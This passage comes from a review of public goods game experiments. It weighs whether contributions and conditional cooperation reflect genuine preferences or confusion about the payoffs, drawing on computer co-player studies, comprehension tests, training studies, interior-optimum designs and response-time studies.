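| Game | Best for own income if others average 0 | If others average 7 | If others average 20 | Typical table of a strong conditional cooperator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 0 | Matches throughout |
| Constant | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 at first, matches above 7 |
| Falling | 9 | 7 | 2 | Falls from 9 to 7, then matches |
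| Rising | 4 | 7 | 11 | Rises from about 4 to 7, then matches |

The last column describes the 27 percent of participants whose tables in the linear game came closest to exact matching. When the others gave little, these participants typically gave almost exactly the amount that earned them the most, and when the others gave more than 7, they matched. Only four of the 148 participants consistently made choices that left everyone worse off in all three new games, and two of those four were strong conditional cooperators.

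These results are hard to explain by blind copying or by a belief that the experimenter wants to see a rising table. In the falling game, the typical table went down and then up again, a pattern that nothing in the layout suggests. Fallucchi and colleagues also found that strong conditional cooperators took about as long over the control questions as people who maximised their own income, 115 seconds against 113. The participants who seemed lost took 201 seconds and gave about 10 tokens in every row of every game. In this experiment, confusion usually led people to split their tokens evenly rather than match others' contributions.

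A dislike of inequality does not fit the tables well either. Take a player whose alpha and beta in the Fehr–Schmidt model are both 0.7. In the constant game she would match the others when they gave more than 7. But if they gave nothing, she would give only 4 tokens, because each further token would put her too far behind them. The typical strong conditional cooperator gave 7. Fallucchi and colleagues think that a norm explains this better, and they write such a person's utility as

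*U* = earnings − *ρ* × (*G* − *g*)²

when her contribution *g* is below the others' average *G*, and as earnings alone when it is not. The number *ρ* measures how much it bothers her to give less than the norm. In the linear game, the last token needed to match costs her 60p, so she matches exactly if *ρ* is above 0.6. When her own interest already takes her to the average or beyond, the norm has no effect.

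The experiment is evidence of an informed preference in about a quarter of participants, but the usual definition of conditional cooperation includes many more. Another 22 percent were weak conditional cooperators, whose tables in the linear game came closest to giving half of the others' average. In the other games their choices were scattered, and their typical table was often close to the one that earned them the most, so the evidence that they followed a norm is much weaker.

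The design also made the payoffs unusually clear. Participants clicked on numbered tokens, each labelled with what it would earn if kept and if given. People who match under these conditions probably know what it costs them, but this does not show that people know it in the ordinary layout, where they type numbers into 21 empty boxes. Fallucchi and colleagues can reply that the labels hardly changed the distribution of types. Strong conditional cooperators made up 27 percent of participants with the labels and 34 percent in three earlier experiments with the ordinary layout, and the difference is not significant. If matching came mainly from misread payoffs, the labels should have made it much rarer.

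They did not run the four games with computer co-players. A participant could have understood from the labels that giving fewer than 7 tokens was foolish, then followed the others' average above 7 because she had no better idea. Contribution tables filled in for computer co-players would show whether she still matched their average when nobody gained from it.

### Responding to a meaningless number

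Katuščák and Miklánek, in *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games*, avoided computer co-players altogether. In their experiment, all four members of a group were human and all received money from the pot, so participants had no reason to wonder who collected the earnings. The researchers instead removed the reasons for matching one at a time. They had 191 students in Prague fill in four tables in varying order, with 10 tokens each and an *m* of 0.75:

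| What determined the others' contributions | The number participants responded to | Average rise per token | Conditional cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own choices | The others' average contribution | 0.495 | 57.6% |
| The choices of three people outside the group | The others' average contribution | 0.492 | 56.0% |
| A computer, at random | The others' average contribution | 0.440 | 52.9% |
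| A computer, at random | The average of three unrelated random numbers | 0.322 | 40.8% |

In the second row, the group members did not choose their own contributions, so a participant had no kindness to repay. Her contributions still rose just as steeply with theirs, which suggests that reciprocity plays almost no part. In the third row, no person chose the contributions, so she had no human example to follow, and the slope fell by about a tenth of its original value. In the last row, the number had no connection with anyone's earnings, so she could not use it to reduce inequality, and the slope fell by roughly another quarter of its original value. Almost two thirds of the slope remained, which the researchers attribute mostly to confusion and anchoring.

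Participants who had already filled in three tables might not have noticed that the number in the fourth was meaningless. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore recruited another 120 people and gave each only one conditional table, of either the first or the last kind. This time they explicitly told participants that the number was unconnected with the others' contributions, and used a quiz to test whether they had understood. The meaningless number still produced 59 percent of the original slope.

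Participants who answered the quiz perfectly responded 45 percent as strongly to the meaningless number as to the real one. Compared with the full sample, they responded more strongly to the real number (0.542 against 0.475) and less strongly to the meaningless one (0.243 against 0.282), as we would expect if conditional cooperation is partly a real preference that confusion obscures. However, the differences were not statistically significant, and the 45 percent has a standard error of 13 points, so the true figure could easily be a third or well over half.

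The experiment rules out the claim that conditional cooperation is only a response to any number on a screen. It does less to rule out confusion as the source of the remaining conditional cooperation. The participant who mistakes the game for a stag hunt wants to match what her group members actually give, so she will respond to their average in the first three tables and ignore the random number in the last. The calculation then counts her mistake as a dislike of inequality. Some of what it counts as following others' example may also be a mistake, because people who don't know what to do may copy others in the hope that the others know better. Participants did have three minutes with a program that showed how each token changed everyone's earnings, which should have corrected some of these misunderstandings.

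The exact shares could also be wrong in the other direction. The calculation assumes that the motives add up, so a person who follows any number she sees will show no dislike of inequality, even if she does dislike it. A wish to please the experimenter may also have contributed, although Katuščák and Miklánek estimate that this explains at most 22 percent of the response to the meaningless number. With an *m* of 0.75, contributing a token costs the giver only a quarter of a token. Both mistakes and fairness therefore cost less than in the usual game, and the shares might be different at an *m* of 0.4.

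The Prague results favour a dislike of inequality as the preference at work, while the East Anglia results favour a norm. The conflict may be largely one of labels. A person who feels obliged to match the others' contributions may feel this even when a computer has picked those contributions, and in Prague her response would count as a dislike of inequality.

### Whether the tables predict what people do

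A table of hypothetical situations would be of little use if it had no connection with how people play. In several comparisons, answers under the strategy method have correlated with ordinary contributions, as Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin acknowledge. The data that Fallucchi and colleagues compiled show the connection clearly. They sorted participants by their tables in the linear game and looked at the single, unconditional contribution that each had made beforehand:

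| Type according to the table | Average contribution in three earlier experiments | Average contribution with labelled tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises own income | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Weak conditional cooperator | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Strong conditional cooperator | 10.2 | 6.1 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the tables capture some lasting difference between people, and participants are not filling them in at random. The difference could still come from misunderstanding, because a person with a fixed but false idea of the game will act on it in both tasks. Someone who thinks she must match the others to earn the most will write a rising table, and will also give a lot in the ordinary game if she expects the others to do so.

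Contributions fell by at least 40 percent from the first column to the second for every type in the table, which favours the confusion side. The experiments used different participants, so the labels may not be the only cause. The lack of labels may also explain why the free riders of 2001 gave 2.0 tokens although they had written only zeros in their tables. Across the three earlier experiments, participants who wrote only zeros gave an average of 1.8 tokens, compared with 0.1 among such participants when the tokens were labelled. Fallucchi and colleagues suggest that people in the earlier experiments worked out that zero was best only when they went through the table row by row, after they had made their unconditional contribution.

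The slope of the table therefore seems to reflect both willingness to match others' contributions and misreading of the payoffs, in proportions that vary with the instructions. *The determinants of trust*, based on large representative samples in six OECD countries, uses each person's slope as a measure of conditional cooperation and a proxy for reciprocity. But the Prague experiment found almost no evidence that reciprocity motivates contributions. If people in one country misread the payoffs more often than people in another, they could appear more reciprocal without being any kinder.

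## Testing and teaching participants' understanding of the payoffs

Participants in East Anglia, whose tokens were each labelled with what they would earn, contributed much less than people in earlier experiments with the ordinary layout. If the labels caused even part of that difference, some people in the earlier experiments had not understood what contributing cost them. Experimenters can check this more directly by asking participants which contribution would earn them the most. They can also explain the answer to only some participants and see whether those participants contribute less. Researchers using these methods have found anywhere from 2.5 to 74 percent of participants in error, even though both methods look simpler than replacing people with computer programs.

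### Mistakes that pass for preferences

Economists use "game form" for the way players' choices jointly produce their payoffs. A participant who fails to recognise the game form may reason well about the wrong game. Her choices can then look like the result of unusual preferences or poor reasoning.

In a two-person guessing game, for example, the players each choose a number between 0 and 100 at the same time, and the one whose number is closer to two thirds of their average wins. If they choose 30 and 60, the average is 45 and the target is 30, so 30 wins. If they choose 80 and 90, the target is about 57, so 80 wins. The lower number is always closer because two thirds of the average is below the midpoint between the two numbers. A player who chooses 0 can therefore tie but never lose.

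Many participants choose higher numbers anyway. Some researchers had attributed this to a basic inability to think strategically, because the game is so simple. But when experimenters presented the game in several ways, they found that some participants had not recognised it from the abstract description. When the experimenters used a simple equivalent in a familiar setting, participants chose the strategy that can't lose. They could evidently reason strategically, so the abstract description must have caused much of their difficulty.

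A mistake in the public goods game can look like kindness because it produces a contribution, which helps other people. A similar mistake in the guessing game, such as a guess of 40, is easier to recognize as a mistake because nobody would call it generous.

Cason and Plott (2014), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition*, showed how a mistake can look like a preference. They did this by measuring a preference they already knew. Each participant held an item worth $2 and named the lowest price at which she would sell it. The experimenters then drew a price at random. If it was at least as high as her asking price, she sold the item for the drawn price. Otherwise she kept the item. She does best by asking for exactly $2. If she asks for $4 and the drawn price is $3, she keeps a $2 item she could have sold for $3. If she asks for $1 and the drawn price is $1.50, she sells the item for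 50 cents less than it is worth.

According to *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect*, 83 percent of participants named an offer more than 5 cents away from $2. With feedback and repetition, the share fell only to 69 percent. The offers tended to be too high and depended on the highest price the experimenters might draw.

A participant who thinks she will receive her own offer, as a seller would in an ordinary sale, could produce both patterns. Suppose that any price from 0 to $6 is equally likely. She believes that an offer of *p* dollars earns her, on average,

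*p* × (6 − *p*)/6 + 2 × *p*/6

and this is largest when *p* is 4. If the highest possible price rises to $8, her best offer on the same false belief becomes $5. An experimenter who did not know what the item was worth would conclude that she valued it at $4 or $5, and that an irrelevant detail had changed her valuation.

Cason and Plott conclude that mistakes "can masquerade as having been produced by nonstandard preferences". Their experiment shows that this can happen but not how often. As its title indicates, *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* disputes applying this idea to the endowment effect, the tendency to demand more for something one owns than one would pay to acquire it. Explaining contributions to a common pot as the result of misconception therefore requires evidence from the public goods game itself. *Self-interested learning is more important than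 fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion about the payoffs when researchers asked them directly.

### What the usual control questions miss

The number of participants who appear to understand the game depends heavily on the question they are asked. The next table gives five possible questions about the familiar game with four players, 20 tokens each and an *m* of 0.4. The last column lists what a participant could still miss after answering each question correctly.

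| Question | Correct answer | What the participant may still not see |
|---|---|---|
| What does each player earn if all four give 20? | 32 | Keeping his own tokens would earn him 44 |
| The others give 30 in total. What do you earn if you give 0, and if you give 20? | 32 and 20 | Giving 20 costs him the same 12 tokens whatever the others do |
| The others give 30 in total. Which contribution earns you the most? | 0 | The answer is the same for every other total |
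| Does the contribution that earns you the most depend on what the others give? | No | Which contribution that is |
| Which contribution earns the group the most? | 20 | Giving 20 costs the giver money |

Experimenters have usually relied on arithmetic questions like those in the first two rows. The second question nearly reveals the best choice, because it puts the figures for giving nothing and giving everything side by side. But participants don't have to compare the two figures to answer it, and those who are concentrating on the arithmetic may not do so.

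Researchers learn even less by asking participants whether they understood. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, only 2.8 percent of participants reported that they had not fully understood the task, and excluding them did not change the results. Asking helps to identify people who know they are confused, but someone who has mistaken the game for a different one has no reason to report a problem.

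Testing participants before they play may teach them something they would otherwise have missed. Perhaps for this reason, *Is intuition really cooperative?* tested participants only after they had contributed. It paid them 20 pence for each correct answer to seven questions, including one about which contribution earns the player the most and one about which earns the group the most. It counted participants as understanding the dilemma only if they answered both of these correctly. A late test can still overstate how much people understood when they contributed, because some may work out the answer only when the experimenter asks and pays for it.

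### Misunderstanding what helps the group

In *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017) collected much more data on participants' understanding of the payoffs than most researchers in the dispute. According to Strømland and colleagues, about 40 percent of the 2,042 participants gave a wrong answer when asked which choice would earn them the most, even though they had already passed several quiz questions. The sample is large enough that sampling error is only about 2 percentage points in either direction, although people recruited elsewhere might do better or worse. The mix of behavioural types also differed substantially between confused participants and the others.

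Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, explain that the test had six items and paid for correct answers. It covered both the choice that earns the individual the most and the choice that earns the group the most, and it found substantial confusion about each. Mistakes about the group can affect contributions too:

| | Knows that full giving earns the group the most | Does not know this |
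|---|---|---|
| **Knows that giving nothing earns her the most** | Her contribution shows what she will pay to help | She may give nothing because she thinks it helps nobody |
| **Does not know this** | She may give to help, to make money, or both | Her contribution reveals little about her motives |

A kind participant may keep her tokens because she mistakenly thinks they would be wasted in the pot, and an experimenter will then count her as a free rider. Clearing up confusion should raise contributions from people like her and lower them from people who wrongly expect to profit from contributing, so the effect on the average depends on how many there are of each.

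Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström also compared two ways of describing the game. In the "give" version, players hold their tokens and decide how many to put in the pot. In the "take" version, the tokens start in the pot and players decide how many to remove. With four players and 20 tokens each, the pot starts with 80. If one player takes 20 and the others take nothing, 60 remain and the taker earns 20 + 0.4 × 60 = 44, the same as a free rider earns in the give version when the other three contribute everything.

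The wording substantially affected how much confusion the test detected. People may therefore cooperate more under one description than another because they understand the payoffs differently, even if their concern for others is the same. Fosgaard and Wengström also cite Ferraro and Vossler's finding that people gave less to computer co-players when the instructions called contributions donations instead of investments. If a few words in the instructions can change the percentage of participants who are confused, no single percentage can hold for public goods games in general.

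### Telling people which choice earns the most

If many contributors do not know that they earn the most by keeping their tokens, telling them should reduce their contributions. Researchers in Munich tried this with 93 undergraduates, who played in groups of three with 20 points each and an *m* of 0.5.

All the participants read standard instructions, but 45 of them also read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing would maximise their own income whatever the others did, and that the group would earn the most if everyone contributed everything. It also warned that people who contributed more than their group members would earn less than them. Everyone then answered 16 control questions, filled in the contribution table of the strategy method and played ten rounds in fixed groups. The researchers paid half the participants for correct answers to the control questions, but this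 made no significant difference.

| | Standard instructions | With the extra paragraph |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 48 | 45 |
| Control questions answered correctly | 75% | 81% |
| Conditional cooperators | 60.4% | 66.7% |
| Free riders | 12.5% | 17.8% |
| Average slope of the contribution table | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Average unconditional contribution | 9.23 points | 8.02 points |
| Average contribution over ten rounds | 9.14 points | 7.47 points |
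| Average contribution expected from others over ten rounds | 10.68 points | 8.32 points |

None of the differences the researchers tested was statistically significant, and they conclude that confusion about the best strategy is unlikely to explain cooperation in these games. The best support for this conclusion comes from the contribution tables, where two thirds of the people who had read an explanation of why contributing nothing would earn them the most still wrote larger contributions when others gave more.

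The averages are less conclusive. Unconditional contributions were 13 percent lower with the paragraph, and contributions over the ten rounds were 18 percent lower. The reported figures imply a 95 percent confidence interval for the change in unconditional contributions that runs from a fall of about 3.9 points to a rise of about 1.5. The researchers calculate that they had an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall of 3.81 points, which is 41 percent of the average under standard instructions. If half of all contributions came from confusion, as the early experiments with computer programs suggested, and the paragraph removed all of it, the researchers would probably have detected the fall. They would more likely have missed it if confusion accounted for only a quarter of contributions.

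Statistical models that adjusted for other differences between participants could detect smaller effects, down to 1.60 points for contributions over ten rounds. In models that held participants' expectations about the others constant, the paragraph's estimated effect fell from 1.66 points to about 0.1. However, the paragraph may have lowered those expectations. Someone who has just learned that keeping everything pays best, and knows that the others have learned it too, may expect less from them and therefore give less. A model that holds expectations constant removes this part of the effect.

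In the repeated game, the groups stayed together for all ten rounds, so even selfish players may have had a reason to give early. The researchers acknowledge that the advice that contributing nothing earns the most holds without qualification only for the contribution table. They argue that reading the instructions aloud may have been enough to make it hold in the repeated game too, because everyone then knew that everyone else had heard them. But participants would also have had to believe that everyone cared only about money.

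It is also unclear how much the paragraph taught people. Participants who read it did not do significantly better on the control questions and still got about a fifth of the answers wrong. The questions may not have tested what the paragraph explained, or many participants may have skimmed it. Participants with standard instructions received the correct answers to all 16 questions before they made any decisions, so they had more training than participants in many experiments. The Munich experiment therefore compared fairly thorough instructions with slightly more thorough ones, and we can learn little from it about contributions under brief instructions.

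### Training people until they answer correctly

In *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) modified the 2016 Oxford study of contributions to computer co-players. In two experiments, participants had to answer every quiz question correctly before they could continue. The quiz had ten control questions with feedback, which was more training than participants usually get.

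They also wrote a new comprehension question. Participants read that the others in the group had contributed 30 units in total, and were asked, "if you want to maximize your own benefit, how much should you contribute". They were also told that their actual contribution might differ from their answer. Shandong University's *Professor Li Jianbiao's Research Group Makes New Progress in Resolving Cooperative Confusion* (2025), an announcement from the researchers' own institution, describes the aim as separating understanding from action. A generous participant can answer that contributing zero would earn her the most and still choose to contribute.

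By this measure, only 2.5 percent of participants in the first experiment and 4 percent in the second misunderstood the game. Participants gave significantly more to people than to computers, and the distribution of contributor types also differed significantly depending on which they played with. This is good evidence that trained participants care whether anyone benefits. Many confused participants give to computers much as they would to people, so training that reduces confusion should widen the gap between what participants give to people and what they give to computers.

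People still gave a good deal to computers. Wang and colleagues suggest that they were mainly following social norms. For example, someone who feels that group members ought to contribute may do so even when the other members are programs. But participants who had misunderstood the payoffs would also give to computers. Choosing between these explanations depends on whether the new question identified nearly everyone who was confused.

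### How 74 percent failed one question and 4 percent the other

In the second experiment, Wang and colleagues also used the comprehension question from the Oxford study. Participants had to say whether the amount that would maximise a player's earnings in a single round should "depend on what the other people in their group contribute". The correct answer is no, and Strømland and colleagues point out in their letter that 74 percent of participants got it wrong. If all 72 participants answered both questions, about 53 failed this one and 3 failed the new one, so at least 50 must have known the most profitable contribution in one case but got the general rule wrong.

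Strømland and colleagues suggest that some of these people thought their choice could influence what others contributed in the same round, as if they moved first and the others followed. When the question fixes the others' total at 30, a participant with this belief has nobody left to influence and correctly answers zero. The general question doesn't fix their contributions, so she may think the best amount depends on how they will respond. Even after passing Wang and colleagues' test, she could then give money in the real game because she expects to profit.

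Others may have learned the answer for one case without realising that it applies to all of them. The calculation for a total of 30 shows that each unit contributed loses money, but a participant has to notice that the loss does not depend on that total. Someone who only remembers from training that "zero" was the right answer could also pass the first question and fail the second.

A less damaging possibility is that people misread the Oxford question. A player's earnings depend heavily on what others contribute, and a hurried participant might say "yes" with this in mind. The word "should" may also have led some people to answer what would be fair rather than what would maximise earnings. If the only possible answers were yes and no, guessing would have produced about 50 percent errors, so the 74 percent error rate suggests that many people either shared a false idea of the game or misread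 the question in the same way.

Wang and colleagues go too far when they argue that the Oxford question is not directly relevant to whether participants misunderstand the game. As Strømland and colleagues say, someone who fully understands the game and reads carefully should answer both questions correctly. But a wrong answer does not show that confusion caused that person's contribution. A participant may misread an abstract question and still know, when she contributes, that each token costs her money.

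Wang and colleagues tested whether people who fail the Oxford question also contribute differently, and found no significant relation between answers and contributor type. But with about 53 wrong answers and 19 right ones, the share of conditional cooperators would have to differ by roughly 37 percentage points between the two groups for a test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Strømland and colleagues therefore have good reason to discount this result. They prefer the much larger 2017 experiment, where confused participants did differ. That experiment used a question similar to Wang and colleagues' own, so the difference is harder to attribute to wording.

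Experimenters could avoid much of this argument by asking participants for the most profitable contribution when the others contribute several different totals, such as 0, 30 and 60, and paying for correct answers. A person who writes zero each time has probably understood the rule, while one who writes 0, 10 and 20 probably believes that matching the others pays. Experimenters could learn more from this pattern than from a single answer about how a participant thinks the payoffs work.

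### What training can establish

Fosgaard and Wengström make a different objection to Wang and colleagues' experiments. Wang and colleagues credit the training for the low rate of confusion, but they did not give other participants the shorter instructions typical of earlier studies. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the gap between their 4 percent and the 40 percent found in 2017 came from the training. Some of it may have come from differences in the participants or in other parts of the instructions.

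This objection weakens the claim that better instructions cure confusion. It weakens the finding that people gave more to humans than to computers less, because Wang and colleagues made that comparison within their own experiments. Fosgaard and Wengström's other main objection applies more directly to that finding. They argue that substantial giving to computers seems to contradict the claim that confusion is not a problem. If norms explain that giving, there is no contradiction, but Wang and colleagues would need separate evidence that participants felt bound by a norm. Without it, they could attribute to norms any giving that their comprehension question fails to explain.

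Wang and colleagues answered both letters in the same journal. *Reply to Strømland et al* (2024) argues that experimenters should minimise confusion instead of using it to explain cooperation, and *Reply to Fosgaard and Wengström* (2024) defends the same position. This is sensible advice for future experiments, and the critics have no reason to reject it, but it does not settle why people contributed in past ones. Hundreds of those experiments used less training, and trained participants' reasons for giving may differ from untrained participants' reasons. If participants need ten questions with feedback before researchers can interpret their choices, the older results become harder to interpret.

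Together, the teaching experiments are evidence against the idea that conditional cooperation disappears when people learn what giving costs them. They provide much less evidence about how many contributors know this cost without being taught.

### Side effects of explaining the payoffs

Participants know that the experimenter had a reason for including a paragraph about maximising income, and some may take "you earn the most by contributing nothing" as a recommendation, or at least as permission. A person who would otherwise have felt greedy may then keep her money. Contributions would fall, and a researcher who attributed the whole fall to reduced confusion would overestimate how much confusion there had been.

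The Munich researchers reduced this risk by explaining the group's best outcome as well as the individual's, but participants may read that explanation as an appeal to cooperate. The warning that generous people earn less than others might have the opposite effect by making participants more anxious not to fall behind, as the display of everyone's earnings may have done in the 2013 experiment. If these effects occur together, they can cancel out and leave the average almost unchanged, even though the paragraph changed many people's contributions.

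Teaching everyone together may also lower how much participants expect each other to contribute. In the Munich experiment, participants with the extra paragraph expected about 2.4 points less from their group members over the ten rounds. This difference was not statistically significant, but it was larger than the difference in what they gave. The strategy method avoids this problem.

Computer co-players could help separate the other effects. The Munich researchers predict that explaining the best choice more clearly would bring contributions to computers closer to zero, but note that only an experiment could confirm this. Such an experiment could give half of the participants the explanation, then have some in each half play with people and others with computers. If the explanation reduced giving to computers and left giving to people almost unchanged, confusion would explain giving to computers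 much better than giving to people. An equal fall in both would be harder to interpret, because the explanation might have corrected a mistake or made participants feel free to drop a habit of generosity that they applied to computers too.

### Excluding people who fail

Some researchers deal with confusion by removing participants who fail a comprehension check. The experiments in *Benevolent Characteristics Promote Cooperative Behaviour among Humans* included a prisoner's dilemma, a two-person game in which each player earns more by not cooperating, but both earn more if both cooperate than if neither does. The researchers recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In four of their seven experiments, they warned participants that a wrong answer would eliminate them automatically, and 385 people passed. They worded the questions to make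 very clear the conflict between a player's own payoff and total welfare.

These questions test whether people understand the best choice, which ordinary control questions tend to miss. They also draw attention to the conflict between self-interest and the common good just before people choose, so they may change the behaviour even of those who already understood the rules. Comprehension questions were not possible in the other three experiments, so the researchers used other checks, such as asking people to describe their strategy, and removed anyone who clearly misunderstood. This method is less intrusive but depends on the researchers' judgement. For example, a participant who writes that she gave "because we all do better that way" may have misunderstood her incentives or may be explaining why she ignored them.

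Excluding participants who fail a comprehension test can also bias the sample, because kind and selfish people may not be equally likely to pass. Suppose that 60 of 100 participants are kind and 40 are selfish. The selfish participants have more reason to work out which choice earns them the most, so 30 of the 40 pass, compared with 30 of the 60 kind ones. The remaining sample is half kind, although the original was 60 percent kind. The bias could also run the other way if conscientious people read the instructions more carefully and are more generous.

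The size of this problem depends on how many people fail. Removing 2.8 percent of a sample can hardly change its average contribution, but removing 40 percent can change it a great deal. Making people repeat the questions until they get them right, as Wang and colleagues did, keeps more of them in the experiment, but some may reach the correct answers by trial and error and understand little more than before. Researchers can avoid discarding anyone by recording each person's first answers, letting everyone play, and separately reporting the contributions of those who passed and those who failed.

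## Games in which a mistake can raise or lower contributions

Comprehension tests distinguish participants only by how well they understand what the questions cover. Some economists have instead changed the payoffs so that mistakes don't always look like generosity.

In the standard game, mistakes can only add money to the pot, which Palfrey and Prisbrey describe as a form of censoring. People might just as easily keep tokens by mistake when giving would earn them more, but giving never earns a player more in the standard game, so experimenters record only the errors that look like altruism.

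### Moving the best contribution away from zero

To let errors fall on both sides, experimenters can make each additional token kept worth less than the last, as Fallucchi and colleagues did in three of their four games. Suppose four players have 20 tokens each, and a player who keeps *x* tokens earns

2*x* − 0.05*x*²

from them. Each token in the pot pays 1 to every member, so *m* = 1. One more token kept is worth about 2 − 0.1*x*, which falls to 1 when *x* is 10. A selfish player therefore keeps 10 and gives 10, whatever the others do. This earns her 25, plus whatever the others' contributions bring her, compared with 20 if she gives nothing or everything.

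The group still earns the most when everyone gives everything, because a token in the pot pays 4 in total and a token kept is never worth more than 2. Kindness therefore raises contributions, but a mistake can now raise or lower them. Selfish players who choose at random give 10 on average, which is also the contribution that earns a selfish player the most, so their mistakes don't raise the average above that level.

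The errors cancel out only because the optimum is in the middle. If the private account pays 2.3*x* − 0.05*x*², the best contribution is 7, and if it pays 1.5*x* − 0.05*x*², the best contribution is 15. Random players average 10 in every case:

| Best contribution for a selfish player | Average of random players | What the experimenter sees |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | Excess of 10 |
| 7 | 10 | Excess of 3 |
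| 10 | 10 | No excess |
| 15 | 10 | Shortfall of 5 |

Contributions above a single low optimum are weak evidence of kindness, since random errors would also raise them. Comparing several optima is more informative, because errors move contributions towards the middle of the range whether the optimum is high or low, while kindness raises them wherever there is room.

Games of this kind can also reveal weak kindness that the linear game hides. A player who values other people's tokens at a tenth of her own gives nothing in the linear game with *m* = 0.4. Here she gives 13 tokens, because the eleventh costs her only 0.05 and brings the others 3. But small mistakes cost just as little. A player who misses the optimum by 3 tokens loses only 0.45.

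### What people gave as the optimum moved

Keser (1996), in *Voluntary contributions to a public good*, set the optimum at 35 percent of the endowment. Her participants gave significantly more than that, much as people do when the optimum is zero. Sefton and Steinberg (1996), in *Reward Structures in Public Good Experiments*, set the optimum at 25 percent and re-formed the groups at random for ten rounds. Isaac and Walker (1998) tested three optima in *Nash as an Organizing Principle in the Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, and Willinger and Ziegelmeyer (2001) tested four in *Strength of the Social Dilemma in a Public Goods Experiment*.

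Laury and Holt (2008), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods*, surveyed this work. They wanted to know whether the giving that persists in linear games, sometimes after 60 rounds, is only leftover noise that cannot fall below zero. Menietti, Recalde and Vesterlund, in *Charitable Giving in the Laboratory*, draw on their survey and add how often participants chose exactly the best contribution:

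| Experiment | Best contribution, as a share of the endowment | Average contribution | Choices exactly at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keser | 35% | About 50% | 27% |
| Sefton and Steinberg | 25% | About 50% | 12% or 18%, depending on the version |
| Isaac and Walker | 19%, 50% and 80% | About 50% at the two lower optima | 12%, 14% and 20% |
| Willinger and Ziegelmeyer | 35%, 50%, 65% and 80% | Rises with the optimum | 17%, 24%, 30% and 40% |

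The clearest comparison is between Isaac and Walker's two lower optima. Participants gave about 30 percentage points more than the optimum when it was 19 percent of the endowment, and about the optimal amount when it was 50 percent. Kind people should have exceeded the second optimum too, since they had half of the endowment left to give. However, the payoffs complicate the comparison because the return from the pot fell as it filled. A player's best contribution therefore depended on what she expected the others to give, and a wrong guess could look like a mistake or a kindness.

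Willinger and Ziegelmeyer avoided that problem by making the optimum independent of the others' contributions. They found significant excess giving only at the lowest of their four optima. Average contributions rose with the optimum, so participants were responding to the payoffs and can't all have been choosing at random or following a norm of giving half.

The disappearance of the excess fits error well, but it doesn't rule out kindness. At optima of 65 and 80 percent, errors should pull the average down and kindness should push it up, so the two may roughly cancel. A higher optimum also leaves kind people less to add. Willinger and Ziegelmeyer report that their data fit quite well with Anderson and colleagues' model, which includes both altruism and error. In an earlier working paper, *Non-Cooperative Behavior in a Public Goods Experiment with Interior Solution*, they attributed the same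 pattern to differences between players and supported this with simulations.

### Payoffs that change in steps

Menietti and colleagues suspect that the curved payoffs caused some of the errors, because such payoffs are hard to read and near misses reduce earnings only slightly. They recommend payoffs that change in steps, so that each token given earns the giver the same small profit up to the optimum and costs her a fixed amount beyond it.

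They pooled several experiments of this type, in which participants met new group members every round and nobody gave more than 10 tokens. The four-player games come from *Error-Prone Inference from Response Time* (Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund, 2018).

| | Two players, optimum 3 | Four players, optimum 3 | Four players, optimum 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution that earns the group the most | 7 | 9 | 9 |
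| Average contribution | 3.18 | 4.08 | 6.67 |
| Choices exactly at the optimum | 70% | 51% | 59% |
| Choices below the optimum | 11% | 1% | 24% |

People found the selfish optimum much more often than in the games with curved payoffs, and their contributions followed it when it moved. In the two-player games, the average contribution was not significantly different from the optimum. This is stronger evidence against strong kindness in those games than against weak kindness, because the first token beyond the optimum now costs the giver a meaningful amount, so a mildly kind person will stop at the optimum.

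In groups of four with an optimum of 3 tokens, players gave about 1.1 tokens too much. That could be altruism, since each token helps three other people, rather than one as in the two-player groups. But the groups of four may also have made more mistakes, because they saw only a table of earnings, while the experimenters explained the payoff formula to some of the two-player groups.

The game with an optimum of 7 helps to separate these explanations. Almost a quarter of the choices in that game were below 7, and they look like plain mistakes because giving less than 7 lowers the player's own earnings and everyone else's. The average contribution was 0.33 tokens too low. Menietti and colleagues point out that errors of this size would explain only about 30 percent of the excess in the game with an optimum of 3.

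That calculation assumes that nobody gave extra out of kindness when the optimum was 7. Suppose instead that kindness raised the average equally in both games, and that errors pulled the two averages equally far towards the middle. The second assumption is reasonable because Recalde and colleagues designed the games so that a miss towards the middle reduced a player's earnings by the same amount in both. On these assumptions, kindness added about 0.4 tokens and errors about 0.7, so errors account for 65 percent of the excess. The true share probably lies between the two estimates, because players with an optimum of 7 could add only 2 tokens before further giving made the group poorer, while those with an optimum of 3 could add 6.

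### Fast decisions

Several researchers found that people who decide quickly in the linear game give more than people who take their time, and some concluded that generosity is intuitive. But if hurried people make more mistakes, they will also give more in that game.

Recalde and colleagues tested this with 476 participants across several versions of the game. Some participants chose their own pace, and the researchers classed those who took less than the median time as fast. Others had to answer within a time limit or wait before answering. If generosity is intuitive, fast deciders should give more than slow ones wherever the optimum lies.

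Fast deciders gave more than slow ones when the optimum was below the midpoint, as in the earlier studies, but less when it was above. This reversal appeared whether people chose their own pace or had it imposed on them. Slow deciders gave different amounts in the two games, but Recalde and colleagues detected no difference in what fast deciders gave.

The time limits matter because people who choose to decide quickly may differ in other ways from those who choose to decide slowly. A firmly generous person, for example, may answer quickly because the decision is easy for her. But that would not easily explain the reversal, because such a person has no reason to give less than the amount that is best for herself and everyone else.

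Fast deciders may have been giving about half out of habit, which needs no thought and produces the same contributions in both games. But when the optimum was 7, giving 5 made every member of the group worse off.

### When giving everything pays best

Experimenters can also design the game so that players earn the most, both individually and as a group, by contributing everything. Kümmerli and colleagues (2010) used such games in *Resistance to extreme strategies, rather than prosocial preferences*, and people still held back some of their money. The usual reasoning would then imply that people pay to harm each other.

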